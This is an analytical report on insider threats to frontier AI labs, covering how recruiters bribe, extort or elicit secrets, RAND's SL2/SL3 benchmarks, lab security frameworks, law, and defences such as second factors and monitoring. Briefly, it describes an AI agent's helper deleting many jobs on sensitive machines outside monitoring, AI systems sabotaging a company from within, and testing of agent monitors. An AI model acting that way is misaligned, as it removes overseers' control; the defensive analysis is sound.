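RAND groups bribery with other kinds of willing cooperation. An employee may help for money, as a favour, out of revenge or for a cause. RAND's examples include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, and Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst whom Cuba recruited through her political views. A company that screens its staff only for debt would miss someone like Montes.

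In extortion, the recruiter uses a physical, legal or financial threat instead of a reward. The recruiter can also create the threat by persuading an employee to do something that seems trivial, then explaining that it was a serious breach, possibly a crime. They then threaten to report it unless the employee goes further. An engineer who shares one harmless-looking internal document with a friendly consultant could end up in this position.

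A capable attacker can also train someone and help them get a job at the lab. This takes a lot of time and money, but that person needs no persuading once inside. Background checks may find nothing, because the candidate can have real qualifications and no criminal record.

Other recruiters hide who they are, or that they are recruiting. RAND describes seduction, in which an agent starts a long-term romantic relationship with an employee, and elicitation, in which an agent draws out technical details through seemingly ordinary conversation. Conferences are good places for elicitation because researchers expect strangers there to ask about their work. The employee may never realise they have given anything away, and so never report it.

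Outsiders can also put pressure on a whole company, without any individual employee betraying anyone. An investor or donor might offer generous terms at first and later use the lab's dependence on the money to demand access.

RAND also includes hidden recorders in conference rooms, though it classes them as surveillance. In its best-known example, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved American seal in 1945, and the Americans didn't find the listening device inside it until 1952. OpenAI's search team did much better, but an insider who can enter a room repeatedly could plant a device for one meeting and remove it the same evening.

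### How large a bribe would have to be

A simple model of a bribe compares what an employee gains with what they expect to lose. The employee accepts if:

*payment > chance of detection × (lost pay + lost equity + value of lost liberty) + unwillingness to betray*

Equity here means shares that the employee would forfeit. Unwillingness to betray means the extra money the employee would want even if they were certain not to be caught.

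Suppose each employee thinks they have a 30% chance of being caught, and would then lose a year's pay and spend an average of two years in prison. Suppose also that each would want three years' pay to accept a year in prison. The support contractor earns $600 a month, in the middle of the range reported for TaskUs workers in India. The lab engineer earns an assumed $500,000 a year and holds $7 million in shares, about as much as Li reportedly sold.

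| | Support contractor | Lab engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pay | $7,200 | $500,000 |
| Lost equity | $0 | $7 million |
| Value of two years' liberty | $43,200 | $3 million |
| Total loss if caught | $50,400 | $10.5 million |
| Expected loss at a 30% chance | About $15,000 | About $3.2 million |

The last row shows the smallest payment that someone with no reluctance to betray the company would accept. The engineer's minimum is about 210 times the contractor's. (The contractor's liberty has a lower monetary value here only because a given sum goes further for someone who earns little.) The contractor's figure is at the top of the $3,000 to $15,000 range that Check Point saw in advertisements for one-time access.

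The engineer's figure is more than three times the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for an entire operation by a crime syndicate, but well below the $10 million it assumes for a standard operation by a leading cyber power. High pay and valuable shares therefore seem to protect a lab fairly well against criminals who offer only money, but much less well against states.

These numbers depend heavily on how likely the employee thinks detection is. An engineer who puts the risk at 5% would need only $525,000, which a syndicate could pay. Someone who knew that Google had missed Ding's copying for 19 months might well think the risk is that low. Bribes cost more at a lab that catches people quickly and whose staff know it.

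Equity protects a lab only while the employee still holds it. If the engineer has already sold the shares, the minimum falls from about $3.2 million to $1.05 million, although a fine or a lawsuit could still take the proceeds. According to xAI, Li copied the files on the day he received the last of the money from his shares. Nobody has alleged that anyone bribed him. A lab should probably watch access to secrets more closely just after a large share sale than just before one.

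People who are about to leave also have little to lose from dismissal, since they were going to give up their salary and unvested shares anyway. They still risk prison and trouble in their next job. That trouble can be serious, as the order against Li kept him from doing generative AI work for his new employer, at least for a time.

The model still treats the employee as someone who calmly weighs money against risk. Debt, grievance, ideology and coercion change the result in different ways:

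- **Debt** makes money now worth more than the same amount later. If an engineer with urgent debts values a dollar today at three dollars of future income, the minimum falls to about $1.05 million. Debt also allegedly drew Ryan Goldberg into the BlackCat attacks.
- **A grievance** can turn unwillingness to betray into willingness. An employee who expects to be fired also has no future pay or unvested equity at stake. In this example that leaves an expected loss of $900,000, and a wish for revenge would lower the price further.
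- **Ideology** can do the same without any complaint about the employer. Someone who believes that a rival lab, a government or the public ought to have a model may help for nothing, and shares worth $7 million may not change their mind.
- **Coercion** replaces the payment with a threat. The employee compares the expected cost of helping with the harm they expect if they refuse. A believable threat against a family member could outweigh any salary.

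Neither pay nor the threat of prison affects employees who help an attacker without knowing it.

Unwillingness to betray an employer is probably the largest part of most people's price, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Many engineers would refuse any sum. But if 500 people have useful access, a recruiter needs only the one with the lowest price, who could be deeply in debt or furious with a manager. A lab's average pay is therefore a poor guide to what that person would accept.

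A bribed insider also needs access to what the briber wants. Coinbase's support agents could not have copied a model for any bribe, whereas a suitable engineer might already have access to the weights.

### Why ideas are easier to take than weights

Ding took descriptions of hardware and software, Li allegedly took code, and a recorder in OpenAI's conference room could have captured conversations. All three can contain what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a new architecture, a method for cleaning training data, and a way to improve a model after its main training.

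These ideas fit in small files. Two thousand pages with 3,000 characters each take up about six megabytes as plain text, and an hour of recorded speech takes up around 11 megabytes at a modest quality. A two-terabyte model is more than 180,000 times as large as either. A limit on large transfers might stop someone from copying the model, but it would not block the pages or the recording.

An idea can also leak without anyone taking a file. The experts RAND consulted thought that some of the most valuable ideas, such as the attention mechanism behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. RAND found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

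Weights can be kept in a few places, and from SL2 upwards RAND expects labs to store them only on servers, not laptops. Ideas are in code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads, because researchers have to discuss and use them. Many more employees therefore have access to ideas worth stealing than to weights, and most of them need no special permission to see those ideas.

RAND added six attack vectors to its earlier list to cover the theft of ideas. Five of them involve watching or listening to staff, drawing them into conversation, or using what former employees remember. An engineer who leaves still knows how the company trained its last model, even after the company takes back their laptop and cancels their login. The engineer may not realise which parts of that knowledge are secret.

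An internal coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase might reveal a technique to an employee who has no permission to open the files. This would let an insider collect ideas from other teams without breaking into anything. But questions to software leave records, and Alfozan's alleged questions to a chatbot and a productivity tool are now part of the case against him.

Stolen ideas can be valuable to the right buyer. According to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer who obtained everything its rivals had learned in a year could reach the same level with about 35% of the computing power. That would save roughly $50 million on a $78 million training run like GPT-4's. A single stolen technique would save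 much less, and its value would fall once others discovered or published it.

Ideas can also remain useful for several generations of models, whereas stolen weights gradually become outdated. But someone with only a training method still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. A ransomware crew could run stolen weights on rented servers, but it could do almost nothing with a better way to train a trillion-weight model except try to sell it.

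The natural customers for ideas are other AI developers, which can legally get them by hiring experienced people. An engineer can profit from what they know by changing jobs or founding a company, without contacting a criminal. Much of this is legitimate, and the dismissal of xAI's suit against OpenAI suggests that a wave of departures to a rival does not by itself prove wrongdoing. These moves also make illegal copying harder to spot, because an engineer who takes files and one who takes only experience may resign in the same week to join the same company.

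Weights have no comparable everyday route out of a lab, and none of the three cases tested the barriers around them. But the cases suggest that detecting a theft afterwards is too slow to protect weights. xAI says it took 17 days to notice Li's copying. In that time, a connection of 100 megabits per second could carry about 18 terabytes, enough for nine copies of a two-terabyte model.

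## Which attackers the security standards claim to stop

An engineer with legitimate access could copy a model's weights before anyone noticed, so it matters whether a lab's security standard covers employees as well as outsiders. RAND's benchmarks include employees at SL3 but not at SL2. Anthropic's standard covers some employees but excludes those with access to the systems that process its model weights, the people a buyer would most want to recruit.

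### The SL2 and SL3 benchmarks

For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures it considers necessary to stop the matching class of attacker. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as strong logins and prompt software updates, applied across the whole company. SL3 adds measures against attackers who already have some access.

| | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Outside the threat model | An insider threat programme, with background checks for all staff and extensive screening every six months for those with sensitive access |
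| Who can access the weights | Relevant employees, including the "full relevant development team" | Up to 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access |
| How staff work with the weights | On servers, with every sensitive action logged | Only through interfaces that make copying difficult |
| Copies | Researchers may make their own, if each copy meets the same rules | A few central locations, and several people must approve each new copy |
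| Changes to sensitive code | Logged | At least two people must approve, after a security review |
| Suppliers | The security team reviews each new one | Any supplier that could access sensitive material must be about as secure as the lab |
| Outside testing | An accredited company tests the system | An elite team gets the code, a large budget and employee logins |

A lab at SL2 might well identify a thief from its logs, as Google did with Linwei Ding, but only after the thief has taken the weights.

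The SL3 measures would make theft much harder for a bribed employee. Most people who work with the model could use it or experiment on it but not read its weight files directly, and anyone who wanted to copy them would need approval from several colleagues, including a senior executive. RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at this level, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely.

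Even so, SL3 is not meant to stop every insider. RAND's examples for this level include disgruntled employees and industrial spies, but an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service would have the resources of a higher class of attacker. For people with direct access to the weights, SL4 adds a programme as strict as the one the US government uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. It also adds occasional integrity tests and a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the code that controls access to the weights.

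The SL3 rule on suppliers is very demanding if taken literally. For example, a lab that sent Mercor its confidential instructions for grading answers should first have confirmed that Mercor was about as secure as the lab. RAND also says that no third-party service should have access to the weights, but it lets a lab keep them with a cloud provider on a network reserved for sensitive data. It is unclear how the ban applies to the provider's own staff, who may be able to reach the machines.

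### How RAND chose the measures

Fourteen of RAND's 32 interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government security specialists, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations. Only two specialised in insider threats.

RAND revised the experts' feasibility scores for each attack over several rounds of feedback, then held workshops where the experts could argue in person. It generally placed each security measure at the lowest level at which attackers had a realistic chance of carrying out the attack it was meant to prevent. It changed some of these placements after further consultation.

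The benchmarks are therefore careful expert opinion, which RAND did not test by attacking SL2 and SL3 systems. RAND describes them as a rough guide for security teams and warns against treating them as a complete standard. Many of the experts also worked for the kind of company that would have to apply the measures. This gave them relevant knowledge, but perhaps also a reason to prefer measures their employers would accept.

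The experts largely agreed about SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more security and others slightly less. They disagreed much more about defending against states. Some argued that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states. The experts also found it easier to agree on which measures to include than on which matter most, which is a problem for a lab that can't introduce all of them at once.

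Experts argued heatedly about limiting how much data can leave systems with access to the weights. Some considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they wouldn't stop theft and would badly disrupt ordinary work.

### How many people should have access

SL3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output. Up to 50 can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 can make copies. Some experts wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, and only the limit on copying is close to that.

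A simple calculation supports their side. If 1% of people would accept a bribe, independently of each other, the chance that a group includes at least one of them is about 18% for 20 people, 39% for 50, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. The 1% is invented, but at any plausible rate the chance rises quickly with the size of the group.

However, the calculation treats everyone with access as equally dangerous. A hundred people who can only use a restricted interface may be less of a risk than five who can copy the files. RAND similarly argues that better interfaces would let more researchers work with a model without making it much easier to steal. The number of people who could steal the weights, alone or with one accomplice, is probably more informative than the total number with access.

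### Anthropic's changing exclusions

Anthropic's security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It is different from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model released under ASL-3.

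Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, including criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". But the only insiders it covers are people without access to systems that process the weights, which it calls basic insider risk. Anyone who has persistent access to those systems, or can request temporary access, counts as a sophisticated insider and is out of scope.

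"Sophisticated" therefore describes a person's access, not their skill. An engineer with standing access to the weights is a sophisticated insider even if they are careless, while a skilled hacker in the sales department is a basic one. The standard would cover an employee like Coinbase's support agents, who would have to break into the systems that hold the weights, but not the engineer with access whom a well-informed recruiter would choose.

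Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day it changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, and called the change a "minor revision". It activated ASL-3 the same month. Anthropic may have weakened the standard so that it could meet it, though the timing doesn't prove this.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons:

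- The weapons risks that ASL-3 addresses involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards on almost any request, is more likely to cause this than theft.
- Only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing the model, so they don't significantly affect the level of risk.
- The risks from AI that automates research mostly come from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

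These reasons make some sense if the only goal is to keep thousands of strangers from getting help with a weapon. They are much weaker when the attacker is a state or a rival company, which needs only one copy. Having few capable employees reduces the number of possible thieves, but an outsider needs to recruit only one of them. An insider could also publish the weights, which would give an unguarded model to at least as many people as a jailbreak would, and Anthropic could not fix it afterwards.

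Critics have also asked how the exclusion applies to the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, where some staff can physically or digitally reach the machines that process the weights. If those staff count as sophisticated insiders, the standard may not cover theft by an executive or engineer at a business partner, even though it nominally covers corporate espionage. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at its partners were authorised to access the weights. The critics replied that a thief with access doesn't need authorisation. The definition seems to support them, because it refers to access to the systems.

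### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't introduce adequate protections in time. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

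Its plan for existing models is to maintain ASL-3 protections or improve on them. Its recommendations for the industry go considerably further:

- For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, developers should take precautions against opportunistic theft. One example is central control over third-party apps and software updates.
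- For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, security should be roughly at RAND's SL4.
- For models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, security should also be roughly at SL4, and even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should not be able to do much more damage with the model's help. Anthropic would extend the restrictions to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

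Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expects from future models. Its own advice to the industry is therefore now to use much stronger protection than ASL-3, including against the insiders that ASL-3 excludes, but the company has not promised to provide that protection. It plans ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of critical AI development, which AI systems would search for problems such as suspicious behaviour by employees. The logs could help a lot if someone acts quickly on what they show.

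*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's assessment of its own risks, reports that sophisticated insiders and states with novel chains of exploits remain out of scope. Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could currently stop them. It also expects weight theft to become more attractive as labs block other ways of getting an unrestricted model, and harder to prevent as they add computing power at providers whose security varies.

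The same commentary gives Anthropic's account of what appears to be the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic says contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key that worked for several models, and that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Bloomberg's source had instead described a person using their access at a company that evaluates models.

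The risk assessment also disclosed that roughly 50,000 people who worked for vendors had used Anthropic's models for almost a year without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Only the vendors had vetted these people. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. A later review of stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse. The incident shows how heavily a lab can depend on other companies' hiring, although it did not involve weights.

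### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties security to what a model can do. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs security controls of a matching standard. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified suitable controls. The security requirements include restricted access, layered defenses and supply chain security. But the framework mostly describes types of control rather than classes of attacker, so it is hard to say whether it covers, for example, an engineer with standing access to the weights.

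Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is easier to compare because it uses RAND's levels. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could fully automate it.

RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, so a model that could help build a biological weapon could meet Google DeepMind's recommended level without any protection designed to stop a bribed engineer. The company's actual security may well be better than this minimum. Google DeepMind recommends its strongest protection against theft for automated AI research. Anthropic's reasoning in 2025 might suggest the reverse ranking, because it treated weight theft as mostly irrelevant to the risks from that research.

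### What the law requires

GovAI describes company frameworks like these as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents, so its legal commitments may differ from those in its policy.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law does not set a minimum level of security or require an insider programme, so a company could comply by publishing modest commitments and keeping them.

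California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, but no state inspector routinely tests a lab's defenses. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the most likely to notice a broken commitment. A company has to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign state stole a model and quietly used it, the lab might have no duty under this law to tell anyone.

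The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. The code is more specific than SB 53 about several of the dangers that matter here:

- A company has to state which attackers its security should stop, and these must include insiders as well as outside attackers who don't work for a state.
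- It should run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might obtain, access to unreleased weights.
- It has to report the theft of a model's weights within five days of learning about it, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises these duties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A standard like ASL-3, which doesn't cover anyone with access to the systems that process weights, may not satisfy a requirement to cover insiders. The Commission could ask Anthropic to explain this, and has more power than an outside researcher to get an answer.

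Closer supervision is possible. A separate RAND study outlines four arrangements: standards that a government enforces on high-risk developers, an industry group that certifies its members, government authorisation of developers whose AI its agencies could use, and self-regulation with more government help. The last is closest to the current American situation.

### Which level the labs have reached

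Public estimates put frontier labs at around SL2 or SL3, but they rest on little evidence that outsiders can check. In the undated talk *Security*, Thiergart estimates that most labs are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few may have started on SL4. Thiergart presents this as a personal estimate and says it is "not publicly stated anywhere".

A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, gives a slightly more optimistic assessment, describing frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights suggests only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

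Anthropic's own statements cast some doubt on the more optimistic estimate. RAND's SL3 should stop an insider who starts with significant access, and Anthropic doesn't claim to do that. But the ten controls it listed in August include two-party approval for access to weights, an SL3 measure, and a list of approved programs, which RAND expects in strict form only at SL4. A lab can evidently be ahead of SL3 in some respects and behind it in others. Since an attacker would look for the weakest part, a single number for the whole company may overstate its security.

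Outsiders can't easily tell how well these controls work. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but removed them from the public version of its assessment and didn't say which six controls they applied to. This makes sense for security, because a list of weaknesses would help a thief. But a limit on data transfers offers much less protection if it has a large exception, and the public can't tell whether Anthropic's does.

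Other parts of the assessment show how far a company's practice can fall short of its design. In one incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent a task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The company's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agent's helpers, and one of the helpers deleted many other jobs. Anthropic noticed because of the deletions, and might not have if the helper had read files instead. The company has since added controls that would probably have prevented this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive machines.

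Independent testing can find such problems. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The test did not cover the protection of weights.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers to see a nearly complete version of a risk assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request such a review but had not done so for the August assessment, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A review is required when an assessment covers a model past the threshold for accelerated AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic has announced that it has met that threshold, and its next assessment is due by mid-February 2027.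 A reviewer could comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable but could not reveal the redacted material.

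## Which security measures reduce the exposure

A lab can't introduce every security measure at once, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. In large datasets, a second factor at login prevents most break-ins, while phishing training has achieved little in randomised trials. Few of the measures closest to the weights have any public test results, so a lab mostly has to judge them by working out what a thief could still do with them in place.

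### Passwords and second factors

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) examines how often attackers compromised the accounts of Microsoft's business customers. Specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 to see which ones attackers had entered, and the researchers scaled up the results to all accounts. They estimated that attackers had compromised 1.0071% of accounts without a second factor and 0.0079% of accounts with one, a reduction of 99.22%.

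This comparison was observational, and companies that require a second factor are probably also more careful in other ways, so part of the difference may have other causes. A second test in the same study partly avoids this problem. In 7,861 accounts with a second factor where attackers had tried to use a leaked password, the second factor stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's app.

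The overall failure rate of 1.44% is low for one account but less comforting for a whole company. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with 50 employees' passwords would have about a 52% chance of getting into at least one account.

Hardware security keys, which the study did not test separately, should do better. A key is a small device that answers a cryptographic challenge from a website, and the answer depends on the website's address. If an employee logs in to a fake page, the criminals get an answer that doesn't work on the real site. The employee also has to touch the key, so criminals can't wear someone down with approval requests, as they tried with Joe Tidy. A bribed employee couldn't read out a code over Signal, but could still log in and do what the criminals asked.

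The keys are cheap. Two for every employee of a 3,000-person company would cost $300,000, assuming $50 per key. Deciding what to do when an employee loses both is harder, because a criminal can phone the help desk and pretend to be that employee.

### Why a stolen session token still works

Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) says that a second factor can block over 99% of attacks on identities. But according to SOCRadar's summary of Microsoft's data, more than 97% of these attacks in early 2025 were attempts to guess passwords. A measure that stopped all the guessing and only two-thirds of the other attacks would still stop 99% overall. The other attacks include the theft of session tokens, which buyers of infostealer logs rely on.

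A stolen token works without the second factor because the employee has already supplied that factor, and the website usually can't tell whether the token comes from the employee's computer or a thief's. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, explain that malware can read the files and memory where a browser keeps its tokens, and that software alone can't reliably prevent this on any operating system.

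Google's Chrome browser has a built-in defense that makes stolen tokens expire quickly. At login, a security chip in the computer creates a secret key that never leaves the chip. The website issues only short-lived tokens, and the browser has to prove it still has access to the key before it gets a new token. A thief who copies a token to another computer can't renew it.

Google reports that Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) have led to "a significant reduction in session theft" but gives no figure. The feature became available on Windows in April 2026, and Google announced in May, in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), that it was on by default for business customers who use Chrome on Windows. Other websites have to add support themselves. Google is still working on extending the protection to single sign-on, where one login opens many services,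 which most large companies use.

Malware that stays on the employee's computer may still be able to use a device-bound session from there. That takes more effort than selling a token in a log, so device-bound sessions should at least make ordinary logs less valuable. They would not have prevented the theft of Drift's tokens, which belonged to an app on a server, not a browser.

### Trials of phishing training

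Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. They randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking. Over eight months and ten different emails, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the control group.

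The content of the email mattered far more. About 31% of recipients clicked on a message about holiday policy, compared with about 2% for one about an Outlook password. An attacker may need only one person to click, and even a 2% rate would mean about 60 people at a company of 3,000.

The effect was small partly because staff completed just 24% of the lessons. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, although people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with. Completing several static lessons was associated with more clicking.

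Earlier results were no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, 801 people who got training clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 who got no training. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up, found a small benefit. But Ho and colleagues point out that emails that only warned of consequences worked just as well, so the lessons may have added nothing beyond a reminder. In *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), Rozema and Davis compared types of training with about 4,000 participants at a financial technology company, and they concluded in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025) that the training was ineffective.

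Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, an analysis of 17 campaigns at a university with 19,341 staff. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. The researchers attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people. Lessons that appealed to emotion or explained how to report an email could remove most of the rest. Dawkins and Haney (2026) report in *Beyond the Click* that experts still disagree about the value of such programmes.

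A lab should therefore assume that somebody will click on a phishing link. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, which reports on the healthcare trial, recommends focusing on two-factor authentication and on password managers that fill in passwords only on the correct website.

### Finding and cancelling exposed keys

Software can't use a hardware key that needs a person's touch for each login, so companies have to protect API keys and agent credentials in other ways. They can scan for exposed credentials and revoke them, or issue credentials that expire before a thief can do much with them.

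Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months. The researchers emailed the owners they could reach. Two weeks later, about half of the exposed keys were gone from the websites, but owners had cancelled only 26%. After almost six months they had cancelled about 44%. Removing a key from a page without cancelling it makes it only slightly safer, since someone may have already copied it or could find it in an archive.

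Scans for exposed keys also need to cover bundled website files and private code. Of the keys in JavaScript files, 62% appeared only in the bundled files that developers produce for a live site, so a scan of the original code would have missed them. GitGuardian found that internal code repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, according to SC Media.

Owners often know about a leak but don't act, which GitGuardian attributes to fear of outages. Of the leaked secrets it confirmed as valid in 2025, 77% still worked when it checked again, compared with 64% of those from 2022. It seems that owners who don't cancel a key within about a year usually never do.

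Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen token is useful. A program requests a new token from a central service every hour or so, and the service verifies the machine's identity before issuing one. The tokens that TeamPCP's malware collected would have been worthless unless the group had sorted and used them within the hour. Short-lived tokens would not have stopped an attacker who stayed inside Drift's systems from stealing new ones as Drift received them. The central service is also expensive to build, and when it fails, everything that depends on it stops.

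*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends keeping an AI agent's keys in a vault that the model can't read. The agent requests an action, and separate software checks the request and adds the key. A malicious web page therefore can't get the agent to reveal a key, although it might still get the agent to request something harmful. The vault also becomes an attractive target. In June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets that customers had stored for their hosted apps, and advised affected customers to replace theirs.

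### Making one insider insufficient

If fewer people can copy the weights, a recruiter has fewer useful targets. Multi-party authorization also prevents any of them from copying the weights alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by specialists who consulted staff at frontier labs, suggests enforcing this with cryptography. For example, a system can split a key between two people so that neither part works alone.

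The value of a second approval depends on who chooses the approver. Suppose that 20 people can approve a copy of the weights and that 1% of people would accept a bribe. A bribed insider has a 1% chance of getting a corrupt approver if the system picks one at random, but if the insider can choose, the chance that at least one of the other 19 would cooperate is about 17%. The draft standard includes advice from NIST, the American standards agency, to consider rotating approval duty for this reason. Even an honest approver provides no protection if they accept every request without reading it.

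Two-party approval causes delays, which are tolerable for copying weights because researchers rarely need to do it, but would be too disruptive for opening documents. It therefore offers little protection for the code and technical descriptions that AI engineers have been accused of taking.

Limits on how much one person can see may be more practical there and for customer data. Suppose Coinbase's support agents could have opened only the records of customers who had contacted them, and each agent dealt with 50 customers a day. One agent would have needed more than five years to collect data on 69,000 customers. A group of agents could have done it faster, but the theft would still have been much smaller if Coinbase had caught them when it actually did.

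### Monitoring and its false alarms

Monitoring software flags unusual behaviour, such as large downloads or logins at strange hours. It is most useful for detecting behaviour that is rare among honest staff. It is easier to keep weight copying rare than document reading, because curious researchers read a lot.

Suppose 2 of a lab's 2,000 employees steal secrets in a given year. The lab's monitoring flags 90% of thieves but also 1% of honest employees.

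| | Number of people | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 2 | 1.8 |
| Honest employees | 1,998 | 20 |
| Total | 2,000 | 21.8 |

Only about 8% of the people flagged are thieves, even though the software seems very accurate. If the lab treated every alert as proof, it would wrongly accuse around 20 people a year.

Watching fewer people doesn't change this percentage if they are equally likely to steal, but it produces fewer false alarms. Among 50 people with direct access to the weights, the same software would produce one false alarm every two years, so the lab could investigate each alert thoroughly and discreetly.

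A second, independent signal helps much more. If both signals were equally accurate and the lab acted only when both flagged the same person, it would catch 1.6 thieves and flag 0.2 honest employees, so about 89% of the alerts would be correct. But real signals are seldom independent. For example, someone finishing a project before leaving for another job may download many files and work late for innocent reasons.

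Personnel records could provide another signal. The NIST guidance in the draft standard mentions compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behaviour or conflicts with colleagues. It also warns that using these records could raise serious privacy concerns, and advises involving lawyers. Most people who quarrel with a manager never steal anything, so this signal alone would produce even more false alarms than unusual downloads.

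Heavy monitoring can also make the problem worse. Employees who feel like suspects may resent the company and hesitate to report a strange message from a recruiter to the security team. A lab can reduce this harm by explaining what it records, restricting who can see it, and letting employees respond to an alert before anyone draws conclusions.

### Reporting, rewards and help with debts

Encouraging staff to report approaches may be the cheapest measure against recruiters. In the earlier example, a recruiter contacts employees one at a time, and 1% would accept an offer while 10% would report it, so the recruiter has about a 9% chance of success. Raising the reporting rate to 30% would cut that chance to about 3%, while halving the share who would accept would cut it only to about 5%.

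To report a recruiter's approach, an employee has to know whom to contact and believe that reporting won't hurt their career. Reporting is hardest for someone who has already replied to the recruiter or accepted a small payment. If a lab dismisses everyone in that position, the next person has a reason to keep quiet. The lab could instead promise leniency to anyone who comes forward before doing serious damage, provided it also temporarily suspends their access.

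Rewarding employees who report recruiters could also help. A lab that paid $50,000 for a report leading to a confirmed recruiter would offer twice what CrowdStrike's insider reportedly agreed to take, with no risk of prison. Some employees might make up recruitment attempts to claim the money, so the lab would have to ask for messages or other evidence.

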